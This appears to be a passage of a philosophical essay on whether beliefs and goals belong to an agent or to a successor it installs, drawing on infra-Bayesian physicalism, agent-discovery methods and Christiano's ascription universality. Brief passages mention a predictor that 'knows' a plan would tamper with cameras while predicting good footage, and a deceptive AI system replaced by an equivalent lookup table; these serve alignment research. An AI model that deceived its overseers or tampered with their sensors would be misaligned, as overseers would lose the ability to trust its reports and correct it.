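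In those cases the argument depends on premise 4, which describes how a rational agent should behave. Actual agents don't always behave that way. People can lose beliefs without evidence, for example through hypnosis. The premise also assumes that the agent who rejected the belief still exists. Someone who favours the replacement reading can deny this. On that reading, S is a different agent from O, with its own beliefs, and there is nothing odd about one agent building another that disagrees with it.

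Parfit's treatment of rationality fits this defence. He imagined a self-interest theory on which people should believe a rival theory, and on the rival it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for us. Some writers thought this supported the rival. Parfit answered that if the self-interest theory is true, the rival is false, and if it isn't true, it can't support anything. In the same way, O's reasons for installing a one-boxer don't show that O saw any merit in the one-boxer's reasoning. Parfit returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), responding to David Gauthier, who held that acting rationally requires acting morally even when we know that it will be worse for us.

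Causal decision theorists often take a similar view of Newcomb's problem. Meacham reports that when they are told one-boxers end up richer, their standard reply is that the predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational. On this view S resembles the drugged man, in that O was rational to become S but S's choices are not rational. Functional decision theorists disagree because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent does from it, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An online post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions, and that the newer theories would be better called "commitment theory". If so, an observer could describe S as a causal decision theorist whose commitments settle some of its choices in advance.

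Attributing S's beliefs to S alone works well for the drugged man, because nothing he believed an hour ago helps predict what he will say to the robber next. It works less well for the S that takes one box when the predictor copied its code after seven o'clock and both when he copied it before. S's beliefs about the boxes are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The difference comes from O's position at seven o'clock, when O could influence only predictions based on later copies. The observer can predict S's bets from S's beliefs alone, but to predict where its commitment stops, she needs to know what O believed it could still change.

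## Finding the original and the successor among the programs a world runs

Until now, the observer has known which machine O ran on, which signals were its observations and actions, and when S took over. Suppose instead that she has only a description of a physical world, with nothing in it labelled as an agent. She then has to find O and S before she can ascribe beliefs to them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes how hard this is even with people. A person's inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the edge of the brain or the cortex. And watching someone doesn't reveal what they would have done in other circumstances.

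Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism that might solve these problems. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that it uses credal sets in place of single probability distributions.) It starts from a flaw in agents like AIXI, which describe the world only through their own observations. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an agent's camera. The agent might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black. That idea is simple to state in terms of pixels but extremely complicated to state in terms of physics, in which no one camera is special.

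A physicalist agent instead describes the world without reference to itself, then searches that world for places where its own source code is running. It expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. An observer can search for O and S in the same way.

### Which programs a world runs

In this theory, a hypothesis Θ is a credal set over pairs (γ, φ). Each γ assigns outputs to programs and belongs to Γ, the set of candidate assignments, as in Kosoy's model of metacognitive agents. Each φ is a physical state from a set Φ of possible states, and may be a complete history of the world. A hypothesis can therefore express a connection between computations and physics, such as that a screen shows whatever P outputs.

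The bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into an account of which programs the world runs. It adds to each pair a set α, which contains the assignments that the physical facts leave open and must include γ. The world runs a program if every assignment in α gives that program the same output.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains this with the product 7 × 9. If the members of α disagree about the answer, nothing in the physical world can depend on it. In that case, nobody has worked out 7 × 9 in their head or entered it into a working calculator. Nor has anybody arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, since that would also count as running the program in this sense, even without a computer.

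The exact rule uses substitution. A distribution over triples (γ, α, φ) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it passes this test for every function s from Γ to Γ:

1. Replace each γ with s(γ).
2. Discard every triple in which s(γ) is not a member of α.
3. Ignore α. What remains must be one of the distributions in Θ.

(Discarding triples can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.) The idea is that any member of α could have been the true assignment given the same physical state.

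As an invented example, suppose program P outputs S-rain or S-dry, and program Q outputs 0 or 1. The only physical fact is what a screen shows, and the hypothesis is only that the screen shows P's output.

| Assignment | Output of P | Output of Q | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ₁ | S-rain | 0 | S-rain |
| γ₂ | S-rain | 1 | S-rain |
| γ₃ | S-dry | 0 | S-dry |
| γ₄ | S-dry | 1 | S-dry |

If the screen shows S-rain, α can contain both γ₁ and γ₂, because each is consistent with the screen. It can't contain γ₃ or γ₄, since substituting either would give a world in which P outputs S-dry and the screen shows S-rain. γ₁ and γ₂ agree about P but disagree about Q. The world therefore runs P, but nothing on the screen requires it to run Q.

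This result depends on using a credal set. Suppose the hypothesis instead assigned probability 0.5 to Q's output being 0. Replacing γ₂ with γ₁ would raise that probability to 1, so the substitution test would fail, and α could no longer contain both assignments. Q would then count as running, although nothing depends on it. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running in every world. To ask whether a world runs P, the observer therefore has to leave P's output open, even if she could easily work it out.

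A world can also run a program with some probability. A screen that shows P's true output 90% of the time behaves like one that shows it 80% of the time and picks an output by coin toss the rest of the time, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Under a hypothesis that leaves P's output completely open, the world then runs P with a probability of at least 0.8. In general, this lower bound is the total variation distance between the distributions of physical outcomes expected under P's two possible outputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

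We can apply this to the weather, though Kosoy and Appel don't. On the single-agent reading, O gives rain a probability of 0.9 if P outputs S-rain and 0.1 if it outputs S-dry. If O left P's output open in the same way, it would conclude that the weather itself, like the unreliable screen, runs P with a probability of at least 0.8. An O that sees no link between P's output and the weather has no such reason to think that P runs anywhere but on O's own computer. So the two readings attribute different views to O about what the atmosphere computes.

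### Which of these programs are agents

In this theory, an agent is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action. A history counts as one the agent has really had if the world ran the agent's program on every earlier part of it. The program also has an output for histories that never occur, so an observer who finds the program can learn what the agent would do in all of them.

Most programs that a world runs aren't agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes combining the bridge transform with ADAM, Kosoy's score for how agentic a policy is. The combination would be an agent detector, which would take a hypothesis about the world and return all the agents in it. Kosoy and Appel also give a physicalist score directly. If L is the loss that a policy leads to, where a lower loss is better, then the score of a program G is

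g(G) = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G)],

where π is a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then G scores 10 bits. The theory has no counterpart of AIXI with an infinite score, so it can compare agents but can't measure them against an ideal.

Some agents have an envelope, a computer on which their core runs other programs. If the observer claims that O ran P on its envelope and read the output S-rain, she must also check that P outputs S-rain under every assignment in α. This stops her from treating any convenient pattern in a rock as a query. Kosoy regards the condition as necessary but possibly too weak, because it doesn't establish that the run caused what the agent observed. A computer on the other side of the world might have run P while O guessed the answer.

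How O uses S affects when the detector would find each program. If O consults S on its envelope, the world runs both at once, and the detector may list both as agents even though only O controls the limbs. If O simulates S in detail before deciding whether to install it, the world runs S before any installation. O may be able to predict roughly what S would do without the world running S. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that one can know something about a computation's result without the full computation running anywhere.

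Installation is harder to interpret. Kosoy told Filan that being modified can be seen as a special case of being destroyed. If O is the procedure that chose the agent's actions on Monday, then overwriting it ends O, because the world no longer runs O on new histories. But we could also define a longer program W that does what O does until P's output appears and then does what that output would do, and the world runs W throughout.

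| Program | Before the installation | After the installation |
|---|---|---|
| O, the first procedure alone | Running | Not running |
| S, the installed procedure | Not running, unless O simulates it | Running |
| W, the whole process | Running | Running |

All three programs could score highly, so finding them doesn't decide between the single-agent and replacement readings. The observer must still choose between the original, the successor and the whole process, W, although she now knows exactly what each computes. She could prefer W if one goal and prior explained all its choices and W scored well above the other two. If W needed one goal before the rewrite and another after it, the longer description would lower its score.

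### Whether O is a precursor of S

The observer may at least want to know which agent came from which. Under a test proposed by Kosoy, an agent H is a precursor of an agent G, according to a hypothesis about the world, if H could have followed some policy that would have kept G from running.

O is a precursor of S by this test, because S would never have run if O had followed a policy of never running P or of deleting whatever P produced. S isn't a precursor of O. Whether S runs depends on what O does, and the test doesn't assume any particular policy for O when the observer looks for O's precursors, so she can't count S as running. For the same reason, Kosoy expects the test to exclude people as they are after an AI system has modified them. The system's precursors include the people who built it, as they were before it changed them.

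The test only makes sense if the observer's hypothesis leaves O's policy open. If her hypothesis already implies that O installs S, then imagining that O does something else contradicts it, and no possibilities remain. Kosoy suggests also using less specific hypotheses whose credal sets contain the original hypothesis and which aren't much more complicated to describe. An observer who had watched the installation could then use the hypothesis that O might or might not install S, and ask what follows in each case.

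The test also depends on S running nowhere else. If another laboratory ran the same program S, nothing O did could keep S from running in the world, so O would not count as its precursor. The observer could instead ask what keeps S from running on this particular machine, but she would then need a way to pick out the machine, which is the kind of labelling she was trying to avoid.

Even when the test works, it picks out too many agents to settle whose beliefs matter. O's programmer is a precursor of S, and so is anyone who might have unplugged the computer. O counts as a precursor whether it installed S as an improvement on its own judgement or by disastrous mistake. The test gives the order in which agents depend on one another, but choosing between the readings requires knowing what O thought of S.

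### Choosing which program to serve

A system that has to act on someone's behalf can't leave the choice open. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes such a system under the name Physicalist Superimitation. It would work out what its user wants and pursue that more effectively than the user could, for instance by running computations that the user has no time for. An earlier version, built around the precursor test, would have combined the goals of all the human precursors. The later one looks for a single user. For each hypothesis about the world, it would:

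1. identify all the agents;
2. identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each hypothesis. In a more elaborate version, the system would also infer each possible user's prior and look for a bargain between them. This is an informal specification of what the system should optimise, and Kosoy doesn't yet have an algorithm for it.

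The system would find its user through cause and effect. It starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs, while it can see much of what the user does. No other agent is in such a tight loop with it. Kosoy has suggested measuring how tight a loop is by imagining that one agent acts at random and asking how much the other's observations reveal about the action. If a user presses one of two keys at random and the system always detects which, the observation carries one bit of information. If the system misreads the key one time in ten, the observation carries only about 0.53 bits.

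The system would use only the user's past up to the moment it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by making them easier to please. The cutoff loses less information than one might expect, because the user is a program. The system can identify that program from the user's early behaviour and then work out what the user would do in any later situation.

#### A user who rewrites itself

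Suppose that O is the user and installs S some weeks after the cutoff. O wants accurate forecasts, and S wants pleasant ones. Kosoy doesn't discuss this case, but her specification has consequences for it. If the system can produce either a report that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for pleasantness or one that scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for pleasantness, and it has identified its user as O, it will produce the first, even though S, the current agent, would prefer the second.

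The cutoff is meant to keep the system serving O's earlier goals if the system itself talked O into changing them. This is less obviously right if O changed its mind after careful thought that had nothing to do with the system. O's own utility function might allow for that kind of change. If O had always wanted whatever goals its best reflection would lead to, the system could carry out that reflection and serve the result. But if O merely drifted into S's goals, or adopted them for some advantage, the system would go on serving goals that no living agent has.

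The outcome also depends on which program the system finds. The whole process W includes what S would do, so a utility function that fits W has to account for S's choices as well as O's. Up to the cutoff, however, W has behaved like a program that would never install anything. Kosoy notes that the system will still need a way to choose between equivalent programs and will probably use description length. If W takes 512 bits to describe and the program without an installation takes 500, a preference for shorter descriptions would favour the second. The system would then model its user as an agent that was never going to rewrite itself.

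If O installed S before the system started up, S is the agent present, but W is running too. A detector that listed both as agents might count two users and reject a true hypothesis. The system would again need a rule for which program counts as the user.

Kosoy considers the more general objection that people may consist of several agents or have preferences that change over time. She answers that the theory may need extending, but that it may also work as it is, because agents spread over one person's lifetime might cooperate so well that they behave like a single agent. That could be true of an O and an S that trusted each other, but not of the man who takes a drug to defeat a robber, because his drugged self won't cooperate with anyone.

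The choice of user affects beliefs as well as goals. By Kosoy's criterion, a system is aligned with its user if it maximises the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. She thinks this is less limiting than it sounds, because the system can start from those beliefs and gather more evidence. She also conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same world will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. If that is true, an S that kept O's memories and had a similar prior would eventually agree with O, and it would matter less which of them supplied the beliefs. The conjecture doesn't cover an S that gives rain a probability of 0.9 regardless of the evidence.

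### Computations that an agent would rather avoid

The original form of infra-Bayesian physicalism puts a strange restriction on what agents can want. In the screen example, α could contain both γ₁ and γ₂, but the bridge transform also allows α to contain only γ₁, in which case the world runs Q as well. The transform can show that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look at the screen might reveal some component that depends on Q.

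The agents in this theory judge a policy by the worst case that their hypothesis allows. An agent that hated Q running would therefore have to assume that Q was running whatever it did, so its hatred could never affect its choices. Preferences can affect an agent's choices only if they never treat more computation as worse, other things being equal. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and that creating another copy of oneself can't be bad. People seem to disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

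The monotonicity principle would limit what an observer could ascribe to O. Suppose O expects S to be miserable and refuses to install it for that reason. The observer couldn't attribute the refusal to a wish that S never run. She would have to say O was protecting other computations that the installation would stop, such as O's own future thoughts. That explanation would fail if O also refused to run S on a spare machine where it would displace nothing.

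Monotonicity would also affect Physicalist Superimitation, because a system built on the original theory might ignore a user's wish that certain computations not take place. Kosoy thought this might not matter much in practice, as the system would have no strong incentive to run them. In a later review of her agenda, however, she called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the original transform with a conservative one. Roughly, the new transform keeps only the cases in which α is as large as possible, and those that result from substituting one member of α for another. If the screen shows S-rain, α must then contain both γ₁ and γ₂, and the world definitely doesn't run Q. An agent can now act on a dislike of Q, and an observer can say that O refused to install S because it didn't want S to run.

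This may have a drawback. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change, which kept only the largest sets, and expected it to interfere with learning. Under the original transform, describing the world in more detail can only narrow down which programs it runs. Suppose the observer describes the screen and later notices a small lamp that shows Q's output. Before she noticed it, the original transform left open the possibility that the world runs Q, but the conservative one ruled it out. With the conservative transform, she should therefore treat the claim that no copy of S is running as provisional until she has examined the world in enough detail.

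### Which system would have adapted

The agent detector scores a program by how well it does, but a procedure can do well without being able to adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

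Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn about this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal graph with extra variables, called mechanisms, for the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the usual place of the cheese. An arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule represents the mouse's adaptation.

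Further experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse also adapts to the iciness of the floor, but it would stop doing so if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, so position is only a means. The same kind of test could show whether O values having S for its own sake. If O would stop caring which successor it had once successors no longer affected its earnings, then it wants S only for the money.

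Systems made by other systems are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater. Similarly, they generally don't count a machine-learning policy that stays fixed after training as an agent, but they do count the training process.

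They don't discuss successors, but O and P could be related to S as the designers are to the thermostat. Suppose the rain tickets change to pay out on dry days. What adapts to this change depends on how P and S work.

| Design | Change announced before O runs P | Change announced after the installation |
|---|---|---|
| P designs S for the current rules, and S never learns | P produces a different successor | S goes on buying the same tickets |
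| P ignores the rules, and S learns | S adapts once it is running | S adapts |
| P ignores the rules, and S never learns | Nothing adapts | Nothing adapts |

In the top row, the agent by this definition is the process in which O uses P to produce S, and the observer should look for S's goal there. S itself isn't an agent, however well it bets. In the middle row, S is itself an agent, and the observer can ascribe a goal to it without knowing where S came from. In the bottom row, neither P nor S responds to the rules, but O may still be an agent if it would have run a different program, or none, after hearing about the tickets.

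The agency score could rate the S in the top row very highly, because S does well in the world as it is. The causal test gives a different result, and each approach suits a different purpose. While the rules stay the same, an observer can predict S by supposing that it wants money. Once they change, S will lose money on every ticket, and she will predict it better by treating its purchases as habits it got from a process that wanted money. The causal test also answers only half of her question, because it identifies decisions and goals but not the prior that S acts on.

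#### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a learning system with an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Their algorithm identifies both parts as agents. The critic's goal is to match its estimates to the real reward, while the actor's goal is only to get a high estimate from the critic. If actions start to have different effects, the actor changes its behaviour only because the critic's estimates have changed. A core that always obeys S closely resembles this actor, so their method would probably count the core and S as two agents with different goals.

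An online summary of *Discovering Agents* adds that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables the modeller chooses. One commenter preferred to describe an actor and a critic as a single agent, treating the critic's estimates as part of how the actor decides. An observer of O and S can likewise use one variable for O's decisions and another for S's, or a single variable for everything the machine does.

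The same reader raised an objection that applies directly to agents that rewrite themselves. In the mouse example, the decision rule changes only between trials. But people and other reflective agents can change how they make a certain kind of decision in response to a single event, and other agents may plan for this. The graphs that Kenton and colleagues use have arrows from a mechanism to the variable it controls, but none in the other direction, so they can't directly represent an O whose decision rule changes when P's output appears on a screen. The observer could get around this by drawing the installation as an ordinary choice, in which O receives P's output as information and follows a single rule of doing whatever the output specifies. The graph would then show an unchanging decision rule, but only because she had drawn it that way.

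## Ascribing beliefs when there may be no single right answer

In the example of the actor and critic, the number of agents depended on which variables the modeller included in the model. An observer could look for a better model, or she could conclude that there is no fact about whether a belief belongs to O or to S, and ask what she can still establish.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano (2019) reasoned about a computation's beliefs without settling which ones it really has. He wanted to know whether large teams of people, helped by AI systems, could understand everything that another program had worked out. He didn't want to claim that there is a unique answer even to what a person "really" believes. So he considered every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the program, and required the team to be better informed than the program under each one.

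### Several ascriptions for one computation

Christiano describes several ascription procedures, which are hypothetical methods for getting from a computation to a set of beliefs:

- Ask the computation questions and treat its answers as its beliefs.
- Assume that it has a goal, and work out what it would have to believe for its actions to make sense. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves might show that it believes a certain line of play is won for black.
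- Find out what its behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, it "knows" that the number is prime. (Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, since it means imagining that a prime number is composite.)

Asking a system what it believes is the simplest procedure, but it misses whatever the system doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. If a plan would tamper with the cameras, the model may "know" this even though the footage it predicts looks good.

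The procedures can also disagree. If the chess program is trying to look human rather than to win, its moves reveal beliefs about how people play. A program that answers differently in Spanish and English could have one set of beliefs for each language. Christiano also allows an observer to ascribe beliefs to part of a computation, so the observer could ascribe one set to the machine before the installation, another to the machine after it, and a third to P.

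Someone who thinks that beliefs are physical things inside the machine will object that only one of these ascriptions can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in one way of speaking, a belief is a particular stored token of a proposition, and that philosophers commonly suppose beliefs help to cause behaviour. On this view, the observer should inspect the machine's memory. She could learn a lot about what the machine has stored and which stored items affect its bets. But if the memory carries over from O to S, the same token is in the same place before and after the installation, and finding it there doesn't show whether it has belonged to one believer or two.

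### Being better informed than a computation

We can't define a better-informed reasoner as one whose estimates are more accurate on every question, because no reasoner could meet that standard. Someone who learns that the sky is cloudy will expect rain more strongly, which makes their estimate less accurate on the cloudy days when it stays dry.

Christiano therefore defines the comparison from an observer's point of view. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, and E¹ and E² for the estimates of two other reasoners. From her point of view, E¹ dominates E² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

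E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹(X) | Φ(E¹, E²)].

Φ is any information about the two sets of estimates that is simple to state and, roughly, concerns only finitely many of them. The equation requires that after she learns any such Φ, her best guess about X is the estimate she expects E¹ to give. If she learns that E¹ gives rain a probability of 0.8 and E² gives it 0.9, her own probability should be 0.8.

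Let C be any computation, and let A be a system that answers questions. We find A's beliefs by asking it. A epistemically dominates C if A's beliefs dominate C's under *every* reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to C.

No fixed A can epistemically dominate every computation C, because some computations will always have more sophisticated beliefs than A. Christiano therefore gives A more resources when C is more complex, and writes the result as A[C]. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. The family A[·] is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. In a practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint, so if C ran for a year, A[C] could use a record of the run instead of starting from nothing.

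The definition has a known flaw. Because the equation must hold for every X, A has to know everything the observer knows, including a random number she has just thought of. A commenter proposed a weaker condition, under which the observer's estimate shouldn't change once she knows A's estimate of X, whatever else she learns about A and C. A reply gave a counterexample, restated here with boxes. A knows that the red box holds 10 and the blue box holds nothing, while the observer knows only that a coin toss has selected the red one. If X is the amount in the selected box, A estimates 5. Once the observer learns A's estimates for the two boxes, she will raise her own estimate to 10, so the weaker condition fails too.

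Christiano hopes that a better definition won't depend on an observer's point of view. He expects that it would have to define justified belief directly, which philosophers haven't managed to do.

### Deduction and self-improvement

In one of Christiano's examples, C searches for a program f that correctly predicts the answers to past questions, and then uses f on new ones. Suppose f makes short deductions from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". We can ascribe to C every statement that f deduces. To dominate C, A would go through three steps:

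1. Follow f's deductions on the past questions, and find that the axioms make the recorded answers likely.
2. Use Bayes' rule to conclude that the axioms are probably true.
3. Follow f's deductions on the new question.

For instance, A might start by giving the axioms a probability of 0.01. Suppose each of 20 recorded answers has a probability of 0.9 under the axioms and 0.5 under guesswork. The odds on the axioms then rise by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, from 1:99 to nearly 1,300:1.

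In another example, closer to O and S, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoning process g, which may have no record of success. People often trust such processes anyway. For example, if a programmer writes an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs that pass a proof checker, she can expect its theorems to be correct before it has proved any.

Christiano argues that in this case we trust g because we trust f and f trusts g. If A dominates f's beliefs, and f has a good reason to think that g will work, A will understand that reason. A then faces the original problem of dominating g, but can now also use what f knows. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case. He worries more about opaque computations that "just work", where a search finds an alien way of reasoning that predicts well, but nobody has an argument for why.

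The observer should begin with O's reasons for trusting P and only then evaluate S. This order doesn't help if O had no good reason. If O trusted P the way the drug-taker trusted LSQ, someone better informed than O would see that the trust was a mistake.

### Whether an adding algorithm has beliefs

In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, one reader suggested that the sorting algorithm quicksort believes that 5 is less than 6. Another asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG has a belief about which format is better.

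Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter about what beliefs a system has. He would even allow a procedure that ascribes to the adding algorithm beliefs about which operations will please God. Ascribing arbitrary beliefs like these to the algorithm doesn't make it harder to dominate. C is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

His position is weaker than the claim that there is no fact. A philosopher who is certain that S's beliefs belong to S alone could use the same definition, since S's beliefs would be among those that A has to dominate. The case for denying that there is a fact is that the ascriptions to O, to S and to the whole process can all be useful, and neither behaviour nor a list of the running programs has singled one out. This makes the denial reasonable but doesn't prove it.

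Under McCarthy's definition, a machine believes only what every reasonably good ascription includes, so if we mistakenly accept a foolish ascription, the machine loses beliefs. Christiano's condition covers everything that *any* reasonable ascription includes. Accepting a foolish one usually does no harm, because A is already better informed.

### Respecting every ascription to O, P and S

We can apply Christiano's approach to a fuller version of the example in which an agent installs a successor to forecast rain, though he doesn't discuss that example.

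O has thirty years of weather records that it hasn't analysed, and it gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5. It knows that someone dropped its barometer on Friday, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the fall broke it. P finds 1,000 past nights with the same barometer reading as tonight and counts 900 that were followed by rain. P doesn't account for the fall. It outputs S-rain, which bets at 0.9 and contains no record of the count.

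An observer who has to respect every reasonable ascription needs both O's knowledge of the accident and P's count. If the barometer works, rain has a probability of 0.9. If it is broken, tonight's reading is worthless and the probability is still 0.5. She therefore estimates

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

This probability differs from both O's and S's. Learning either one gives her no reason to change hers, because she has already used everything they are based on. She also didn't have to decide whether O and S were one believer or two.

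The ascriptions agree about some questions and disagree about others. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains:

| Ascription | Probability of rain | Worth buying at 0.4? | Worth buying at 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O before it runs P | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| P, from its count | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| S-rain | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Whole process, using O's knowledge and P's count | 0.8 | Yes | No |

All four ascriptions make the ticket worth buying at 0.4, so the observer can say that the agent believes it is worth buying without specifying which agent she means. At 0.85, only some of the ascriptions make it worth buying. She can use her own estimate to judge whether the ticket is good value, and so decline it, but to predict what the machine will do, she should use the ascription to S-rain, which now does the buying.

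#### Successors that contain little reasoning

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, imagined replacing a deceptive AI system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table is just as dangerous, but someone who looked for beliefs only in its internal workings would find no deception. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate but the process that produced it can be much harder, and he thought we should be interested in that process.

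S-rain is a small table of this kind. An observer who examined only this table would find the number 0.9, but couldn't tell whether P had counted a thousand nights or a programmer had typed in a guess. Christiano's condition treats these cases differently, because an observer can trust one computation and distrust another that gives the same results.

A good record can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose O tested 10,000 candidates and installed one that had correctly forecast whether it would rain on each of the last ten days. Even if every candidate had guessed at random, about ten would have perfect records, since 10,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 9.8. Christiano's remedy for this kind of selection is to apply the condition to the entire process, including the selection.

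### Which ascriptions are reasonable

Without some limit on ascriptions, the approach would require observers to know far too much. A procedure could factor an enormous number and then ascribe knowledge of the factors to a thermostat, and an observer would have to know the factors to be better informed than the thermostat.

Christiano excludes such cases by requiring that the ascription doesn't do the "hard work". He calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition and relies on examples to show what he means. We could try to make this requirement exact by giving the ascription procedure much less computing time than P, the computation it interprets. If P ran for a year, a procedure that ran for a minute probably couldn't have made P's discoveries itself.

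But a tight limit would also rule out ascriptions that seem fair. One of Christiano's examples is a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation seems to contain a lot of knowledge about them, but to extract it we have to find out which patterns of atoms correspond to which facts about people. Christiano hopes this isn't much harder than finding the physics was, but even then it could take far more than a minute.

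One commenter argued that supplying the missing definition would not be enough, because we can't deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs any more than we can deduce its preferences from them. In his view, an interpreter has to assume how the agent is irrational, and is therefore "prescribing" beliefs to it.

The best reply is that the observer doesn't have to prescribe just one set of beliefs and goals. S-rain's bets, for example, fit a 0.9 probability of rain, or a 0.5 probability if money is worth more to it on wet days. The observer can include both ascriptions and check that she is better informed than S-rain would be under either. She still has to decide which ascriptions are reasonable enough to include. But a mistake there is less serious than picking the wrong single ascription, because including a few foolish ones does little harm unless the procedure that produced them did difficult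 computation of its own.

### When the goals conflict

The observer could combine what O knew with what P found because both were evidence about the same weather. Conflicting goals don't combine in this way. Take again the O that wants accurate forecasts and the S that wants pleasant ones. Someone has to choose a report on the agent's behalf, and a third report is now available:

| Report | Accuracy | Pleasantness |
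|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The third report is the worst by either goal, so she can reject it without deciding whose goal counts. But the first report is best by O's goal and the second is best by S's, and learning more about the world won't change that. Her estimate of 0.8 for rain was better informed than 0.5 or 0.9, but a compromise between accuracy and pleasantness isn't better informed than either goal.

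A defender of the approach can reply that the observer can at least avoid factual mistakes about both goals. She can treat the report's accuracy and pleasantness as separate quantities and try to be better informed than O and S about each. She might then discover a fourth report that scores 0.9 on both, and the conflict would disappear. Many apparent conflicts between goals may be resolved this way.

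If there is no such report, she has to give each goal a weight. Assuming that the two scores are comparable and that O's goal gets weight w, the first report is better when

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w),

which means that w must be more than 6/11, or about 0.55. Christiano's condition doesn't supply that weight. For questions about the weather, the observer could leave open whether O and S were one agent or two, but here she may need an answer, because a single agent that has changed its mind might have no claim on behalf of its old goal, while two agents might each have a claim.
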